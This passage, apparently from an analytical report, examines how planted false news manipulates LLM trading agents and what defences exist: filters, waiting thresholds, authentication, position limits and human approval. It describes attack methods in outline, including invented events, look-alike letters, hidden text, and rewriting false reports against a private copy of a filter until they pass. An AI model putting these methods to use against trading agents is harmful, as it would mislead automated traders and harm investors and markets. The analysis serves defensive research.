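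Judging by Wang and Saxena's 150 identical reruns, a thousand exact copies of an agent with the same instructions, holdings and feed would have traded like one very large agent.

Having several kinds of model in the market helps only if most kinds would reject the false report. Suppose 1,000 traders with equal amounts of money are divided equally among several kinds of model. Traders using the same kind react identically, and different kinds make mistakes independently. The table shows the probability that a false report fools more than half of the traders.

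| Kinds of model | Each kind has a 10% chance of being fooled | Each kind has a 70% chance of being fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 25 | Less than 0.01% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | More than 99.9% |

Variety among models almost removes the risk of a large common error in the middle column, but makes such an error nearly certain in the last column. This is because a report that fools 70% of models will reliably fool about 700 traders in a varied market of 1,000. In that case, variety among models cannot replace traders who have different information, such as someone who has phoned the company.

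Which column is more realistic depends on the kind of false information. In Rizvani and colleagues' tests, look-alike letters fooled FinBERT far more often than o3, so traders using the two models would often have reacted differently. Invented events are closer to the last column. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the strongest ones changed 46% to 72% of each model's decisions, across four models from three vendors.

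Those are separate rates for each model, so they don't show how often the same item fooled all four. That would have happened in about 14% of trials if the models' mistakes were unrelated (0.46 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.72), and in 46% if they overlapped as much as possible. The difference matters a great deal for a market, because when a false report fools only some vendors' models at a time, traders using the others can take the other side of the trade.

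Shared code and training data probably make trading algorithms more likely to make the same errors, as seems to have happened in Nehemya and colleagues' work on price feeds. An attacker can also exploit a popular model by testing many false items on a private copy of the agent and publishing only the one that works best.

Agents that use the same model can still differ in their instructions and holdings. Wang and Saxena assume that agents in a future market will follow nearly identical policies, but in their own tests, false items changed far fewer decisions under cautious instructions than under aggressive ones. Holdings matter too, because an agent that owns none of a stock usually has nothing to sell.

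Many agents may respond to bad news by not buying. In Wang and Saxena's tests of 22 invented events, 69 decisions changed, but not to the action the attacker intended. In 60 of those, the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news. If many agents did this at once, the market would have fewer buyers but no more sellers, so in the formula above, c would fall while d stayed the same.

### From changed decisions to a fall in the market

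Researchers have measured how planted items change individual agents' decisions, but the claim that many such agents would cause a market-wide fall is an inference. Wang and Saxena replayed past prices, so their agent could buy $16,000 of stock without moving the price, and no other trader could respond.

They roughly estimate that a $16,000 order in a thinly traded stock might get a worse price, by $5 to $20 in total, or 0.03% to 0.13%. They expect the effect to grow faster than the number of agents if the agents' orders arrive within a few seconds of one another, because each order uses up some of the offers waiting on the other side.

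Wang and Saxena think a crash like the one in 2013 would require a post that reaches many agents at the same moment, a market with few waiting orders (such as before the opening), and no time for people to intervene. A smaller effect could still do damage at the right time. If agents bought together just before the close, they could push up the closing price, which is used to value funds' holdings and settle some derivatives.

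Finding out how many agents are needed would require a simulated market in which the agents' orders move the price. The simulation would also have to include traders who doubt the report, since a market of only fooled agents would crash by design. Wang and Saxena leave this to future work.

### How many customers let an agent trade

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model use outside tools. At launch they could trade only stocks, according to Quartz (2026). Wang and Saxena report that two other US brokers, Interactive Brokers and Public.com, followed with their own agent products.

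Robinhood's own agents followed in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. Customers choose the underlying language model and can connect their agents to data services that Robinhood offers, so agents running on different models may still receive the same false item.

According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers must approve each trade these agents make unless they turn that setting off. This slows the agents' shared reaction to a false report, although a customer who has just seen the same false headline may approve the trade. Robinhood also says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents, and warns that AI-driven strategies can be difficult to stop in real time.

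Agent accounts are still a small part of Robinhood's business, at about one for every 190 customers. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, and Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* (2026) reports 28.7 million customers with funded accounts.

If all 150,000 agents bought $16,000 of the same stock after one false report, as Wang and Saxena's agent did, they would spend $2.4 billion in total. This is an extreme case, because every account would need to have $20,000 to spend, every agent would need to follow that stock and accept the report, and every customer would need to have turned approvals off or to approve the trade. A more realistic total is 1% of that, or $24 million, which could affect a small company's stock but would have little effect on a stock like Nvidia.

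### What the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have said

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) says that more advanced AI trading strategies could in the future lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also says that greater use of AI could make markets more efficient.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee a year later, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

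By June, Breeden was warning that autonomous trading agents could trigger a financial meltdown if they acted identically. The Bank was also researching "kill switches" for AI, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch that stopped every agent at once would halt trades made on false information, but it would also stop any agents buying against them.

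The Bank of England has more immediate concerns about AI than herding by trading agents. The summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that rapid advances in the most capable AI models have increased risks to cyber security and to the running of financial firms. It treats high share prices for AI companies as a separate risk.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has focused on how each firm controls its own agents. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the FSB consulted on non-binding guidelines that included human approval for transactions above a certain size. That check would catch one agent that tried to sell $50 million of shares, but it might miss 5,000 agents that each sold $10,000 worth because of the same false report.

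Better Markets, a US advocacy group, made a related objection in its response to the consultation, saying that the FSB treated herding mainly as a by-product of firms using the same providers. It asked the FSB to count similarity between models and strategies as a major risk in its own right. Firms could buy from different providers and still use models trained on similar data.

Better Markets cites an October 2025 crash in cryptocurrency prices, which forced the sale of about $19.3 billion of positions, as evidence that the danger is real. But exchanges and lenders force such sales when borrowers' losses reach a set limit, whatever model the borrower uses. So although the crash shows how selling can feed on itself, it is poor evidence that AI models made the same mistake.

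In its final guidelines, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB warns that highly autonomous agents may act unpredictably or outside their intended limits, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people. An agent might trade on false news while staying within all of its limits.

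## How much weight an unconfirmed report should get

Even a firm that keeps an agent within strict limits has to decide how far the agent should act on an unconfirmed report. One option is a filter that reads each item and blocks the ones that look false.

### The limits of text filters

Wang and Saxena argue that such a filter can't reliably stop invented events. Suppose one post falsely reports that police have arrested a company's chief executive, and another truthfully reports an arrest at a different company. Both can have the same length, tone and structure, and both can name a source. The first is false only because the arrest didn't happen, which the text can't show. A stricter filter will catch more false reports like this, but it will also block more true ones, to a similar extent.

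Many existing filters for language models check only for text meant to give the model new instructions. A false news story contains no such instructions, so these filters don't help decide how much weight to give it.

The argument covers only filters that judge one item at a time, from its text alone, before anyone has verified it. It does not cover filters that also use market data, other feeds or the item's origin. Wang and Saxena also treat the similarity between true and false reports as an empirical question. Their main evidence for it is that the signs of credibility in their successful planted reports also appear in real breaking news.

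Some false items look different from genuine ones. A simple check for mixed alphabets should catch the look-alike letters that Rizvani and colleagues used, because genuine headlines rarely contain them. Software also picked out many of the paid articles on Seeking Alpha by their wording, but the people who wrote those articles didn't have to get past such software. An attacker with a copy of the filter could keep rewriting a false report until it got through.

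To see what a filter is worth, suppose that 80% of the urgent reports in a feed are true:

| False reports blocked | Genuine reports blocked | Share of remaining reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 97% |

The filter in the second row stops half of all attacks, but it also blocks half of the genuine reports, so the reports that get through are no more reliable than before. The share of attacks stopped is not enough to judge a filter, because one that blocked every report would stop every attack.

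The number of attacks a filter stops is meaningless without the amount of real news it blocks. If one filter stops 70% of attacks and blocks 30% of real news, and another stops 40% and blocks 2%, those figures don't show which is better. A fair comparison would adjust both filters until each blocks, say, 5% of real news, and then count the attacks each one stops.

Wang and Saxena have designed a standard test based on this principle. It plots how many attacks still succeed against how often the defence interferes when nothing is planted, as the defence gets stricter. For comparison, they report that with no defence, 61.7% of attacks succeed and no genuine news is lost. With the team of agents that has an aggregator, 9.5% succeed, with almost no interference.

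They write that a text filter would improve on the aggregator if it halved attack success while blocking no more than 5% of real news. Halving the 61.7% success rate would leave about 31%, so the filter would still be worse than the aggregator on both measures. The claim makes sense only if they mean halving the aggregator's 9.5%.

A more serious weakness is that the test measures interference on the agent's normal feed, which contains ordinary news. A defence that rejected every report of an arrest would get a perfect score if no chief executive was arrested during the test. Measuring the interference properly would require replaying genuine reports of arrests, resignations and takeovers as they first appeared.

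### A rule for waiting

Some false reports will get past any filter, so a model needs a rule for reports that are only probably true. Let p be the probability that a report is true, G the gain from trading at once if it is true, L the loss from trading at once if it is false, and k the share of G still available after confirmation.

Trading at once earns pG − (1 − p)L on average. A model that waits trades only when the report proves true, so it earns pkG. Trading at once is better only if

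p(1 − k)G > (1 − p)L

which means that p must exceed

L / (L + (1 − k)G)

With G = L and k = 0.4, p must exceed 0.625. If the model could not wait, it would make money on average whenever p exceeded 0.5. The table gives the minimum p for other cases.

| Share of the gain left after confirmation | L is half of G | L equals G | L is twice G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 45% | 62.5% | 77% |
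| 90% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

The share that remains, k, depends partly on how fast the model trades. Rizvani and colleagues' system places its orders when the market next opens. If a company confirms or denies a report overnight, the system loses nothing by waiting for the answer, so k is 1 and trading without the answer is never better. For a model built to trade within seconds, k may be close to zero.

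The probability needed to justify selling at once also depends on the price. Suppose that United Airlines' shares in September 2008 were worth $12 if the bankruptcy report was false and nothing if it was true, and that k was 0.4. Selling at $11.85 risked losing 15 cents to save $11.85, so it made sense if the probability of bankruptcy was above about 2%. Selling at $3 risked losing $9 to save $3, so the probability had to be above 83%.

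Few people could have sold at $11.85 once the price started to move. But the example shows why a doubtful report can start a sell-off even among traders who think it is probably false. It also shows that a slow model needs much better evidence before selling than a fast one does, because the first sellers have already taken most of the gain by the time it acts.

The rule assumes that confirmation is always right. Suppose instead that a second outlet wrongly confirms a share c of false reports, perhaps by copying the first, and that trading on one of them also loses L. Waiting then earns

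pkG − (1 − p)cL

and it can be the best choice only if c is smaller than k. With G = L, k = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the model should ignore reports with a p below 20%, wait for confirmation between 20% and 60%, and trade at once above 60%. If c is 0.5, it should never wait. By the time confirmation arrives, most of the gain has gone, and half of the false reports have passed the check.

Attackers who learn the threshold can also defeat the rule. Suppose a model estimates p from a report's source and wording, and trades at once when the estimate is above 62.5%. In a typical month it estimates p at 70% for 100 reports, and 70 of them are true. If G and L are both $1, trading at once on all 100 earns $70 − $30 = $40, while waiting earns $28.

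Attackers then publish 20 more false reports with the same features. Now only 70 of the 120 reports, or 58%, are true. Trading at once earns $20, while waiting still earns $28. The formula is still correct, but the model's estimate of p is out of date. Twelve extra false reports would have been enough to remove the advantage of trading at once. Raising the threshold to 75% would help only until the attackers learned to write reports that score 75%.

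### Sources with a good record

A source's record helps in estimating p, but the more people trust a source, the more it can gain from a lie. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) studied people who have private information about an asset and can profit from misleading announcements. Because their information is imperfect, even honest announcements sometimes turn out to be wrong. A single false announcement doesn't prove that someone lied, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

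Evidence that a source is deceptive can build up slowly. Suppose an honest source is right 90% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but reports the opposite of it one time in ten, and so is right 82% of the time. Someone who begins 90% sure that a source is honest should still be 83% sure after one false report. If the source is in fact an opportunist, that person would need roughly 150 reports to become 90% sure of the deception. If honest sources never made mistakes, a single false report would be enough to expose the opportunist.

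A real opportunist would save its lies for reports that move prices rather than lie at random. A source with 98 accurate reports about minor matters and two false ones about major events has been right 98% of the time, but wrong about every major event it reported. A trading firm could track each source's accuracy on major events separately, although most sources would have too few such reports for a reliable estimate.

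This mechanism fits company insiders, popular commentators and investors who publish research on shares they have bet against. They know something about the company, can trade on it, and want people to believe their next report too. It doesn't fit the 2013 tweet, because the hackers were exploiting the Associated Press's record and had no reason to protect it. It also doesn't fit an anonymous account that posts once and disappears, because the account has no record to exploit.

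Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary when nobody can easily check whether the insiders are telling the truth. Those restrictions are up to lawmakers and regulators, but a trading firm could give less weight to writers who disclose that they will profit if readers believe them. It would still miss writers who don't disclose this.

Trusting a source less doesn't always make it more honest, according to a model in *Say, Echo, Do* (2026). An institution has news worth v to a share's price, publishes a figure m, and trades. Readers move the price by φ for every unit of m. The institution also pays a cost for misreporting, which increases with the square of the gap between m and v. Its most profitable announcement is

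m = v · (a − φ) / (a − φ²)

where a is higher when misreporting costs more or when trades move the price more. The formula holds as long as a is greater than φ². These are the results for good news worth $1:

| Readers' response (φ) | a | Announcement | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | $1.43 | Sells |
| 1.0 | 2 | $1.00 | None |
| 0.6 | 2 | $0.85 | Buys |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | -$0.71 | Buys |

The institution exaggerates the news and sells at the inflated price when readers overreact, and plays the news down and buys when they underreact. In the last row, it announces bad news and buys at the lower price because misreporting costs it little or it can buy a lot without moving the price.

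However, φ describes how the whole market responds, and one small trading model can barely change that response. The institution also knows the true value and is penalized for misreporting, whereas a stranger who invents an arrest may know nothing about the company and have little to lose.

### Using data less than its past accuracy suggests

The waiting rule fails against attackers because they respond to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes how much weight a decision-maker should give data when people change the data in response to that weight. Its examples include search engines that rank websites and colleges that use test scores.

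In the simplest version of their model, the decision-maker wants to know a true quality η but sees only a published figure

x = η + βγ

Here β is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the figure, and γ is how strongly a particular person manipulates it. People manipulate the figure more when it gets more weight. If everyone manipulated equally, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every figure, but γ varies from person to person and the decision-maker can't see it.

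If η and γ are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error of the decision-maker's estimate is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of underusing the real information, and the second is the damage from manipulation.

| How the decision-maker chooses the weight | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Allows for the effect of the weight on manipulation | 0.59 | 0.29 |
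| Keeps updating the weight until new data no longer change it | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Uses old data that nobody had a reason to manipulate | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, giving the data the weight suggested by its record before manipulation is no better than ignoring it. Re-estimating the weight from manipulated data removes most of the error. Lowering the weight a little further, from 0.68 to 0.59, reduces the error by another 9%, because the drop in manipulation reduces the error more than the lost information increases it.

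The lower weight is hard to keep. Once β is 0.59 and manipulation has fallen, a statistician analysing the new data would recommend a weight of 0.74. A trading firm that regularly retrains its model on recent data would raise the weight to that level, and the manipulation would come back. Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker therefore has to commit to a weight that looks too low. For the waiting rule, this would mean setting the threshold above 62.5% and leaving it there even after a year with little manipulation.

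The exception is when the weakest companies exaggerate the most, but only slightly. Their exaggeration then hides part of the real difference between good and bad companies, so the best weight can be above 1, though it is still lower than the weight that repeated updating would produce.

Frankel and Kartik's argument applies only to a decision-maker whose choices affect how much people manipulate. Google influences websites in this way, but a small trading firm that gave less weight to news would have almost no influence on attackers, and it would lose profits on true reports while its competitors continued to attract the attacks. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks, and suggest that a competitive market will tend towards the weight of 0.68 unless a government intervenes. The argument is more relevant to a company whose choices affect many traders, such as a large news-scoring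 service or a broker that sets the default rules for its customers' agents.

Planted news also differs from the manipulation in the model, where people choose how much to exaggerate and exaggerate less when the reward falls. An invented arrest is equally false whatever weight a trading algorithm gives it. A lower weight might reduce the number of attacks by making them less profitable, but it wouldn't deter someone who only wants to cause damage. An LLM trading agent has no fixed weight for news, so its owner would have to limit the size of its trades instead.

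Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most for data that are easiest to manipulate. In credit scoring, that means relying more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit they currently use, if the history is harder to manipulate. A trading model could similarly rely more on completed trades than on orders that traders can cancel, and more on audited accounts than on posts. This would help protect even a small firm, whether or not attackers noticed the change.

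### Authentication, position limits and human approval

Authentication, position limits and human approval don't require a model to recognise a lie from its wording. Wang and Saxena discuss all three, but the only defence they tested was the aggregator, one of the five directions they propose.

**Authentication** checks who published a report and whether anyone has changed it since. It could have stopped the fake Emulex press release if traders had accepted only releases with the company's digital signature. It would not have stopped the old United article, which was genuine, or the tariff headline once CNBC and Reuters had carried it. Hackers sent the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's real account, so checking the account would not have exposed it, but requiring a signature they couldn't produce would have.

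Rizvani and colleagues say someone could alter a headline at the publisher, on its way to the trading system, or, less plausibly, at the data vendor. A publisher's signature would expose changes made after the headline left the publisher, but not changes made by a dishonest editor, because the publisher would sign the altered version.

The drawbacks of authentication depend on whose signatures the model accepts. If it accepts signatures from news organisations, it can still trade on scoops but is exposed to the organisations' mistakes. If it accepts only signatures from the company concerned, it may wait a long time for news of a fraud or an arrest, and k could be close to zero. Wang and Saxena add that the infrastructure for such signatures doesn't exist yet.

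**Position limits** restrict how much a model can buy or sell because of one report. If Wang and Saxena's agent bought its usual $16,000 of stock after a false report and the price then fell by 10%, it would lose $1,600. With a limit of $2,000 per unconfirmed report, it would lose $200.

A limit doesn't help the model tell true reports from false ones. It shrinks gains from true reports and losses from false ones in the same proportion, so a model that loses money on average will still lose it, but more slowly. In 95% of the cases where planted text changed the agent's decision, it changed the action and not just the number of shares. With a limit, the agent would still make the wrong trade, but a smaller one.

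The limit also needs to apply to the total traded on all unconfirmed reports about a company. Otherwise, eight false reports could lead the model to buy $16,000 of stock, $2,000 at a time. Sales are harder to limit safely. If a model holds $16,000 of shares in a company that really has gone bankrupt, a $2,000 limit leaves it holding $14,000 of those shares until someone confirms the news.

Wang and Saxena propose raising the limit as the evidence for a report grows. This would also weaken the attack on the waiting rule, because a report that scored just above the threshold would no longer lead to a full-sized trade. They expect firms to adopt such limits early because the changes to existing systems would be modest. Yan and colleagues' comparison of a procedural and an adaptive agent comes closest to testing such a limit, but the two agents differed in more than bet size.

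**Human approval** lets someone check a report before the model trades. Wang and Saxena argue that a person who read about an arrest might hesitate or look for a second source, and that using an autonomous agent removes this check. But a false report can also fool a person, as the 2013 tweet probably did.

Approval also takes time. Suppose p is 0.7 and G and L are both $1, so trading at once earns $0.40 on average. A reviewer rejects half of the trades based on false reports and 5% of those based on true ones. If 90% of the gain is left when the reviewer answers, the average rises to about $0.45. If the reviewer takes longer and only 60% is left, it falls to $0.25, which is less than the firm would earn without approval. Approval therefore suits models that trade once a day better than models that trade on breaking news.

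A person who approves trades might notice some attacks that a text filter would miss. If hidden text makes a model propose a sale after good news, an approver who sees the visible headline next to the proposal may question the sale. But approvers review only the trades that the model proposes, so they would not be asked about a purchase the model missed because look-alike letters caused a headline to drop out of its calculation.
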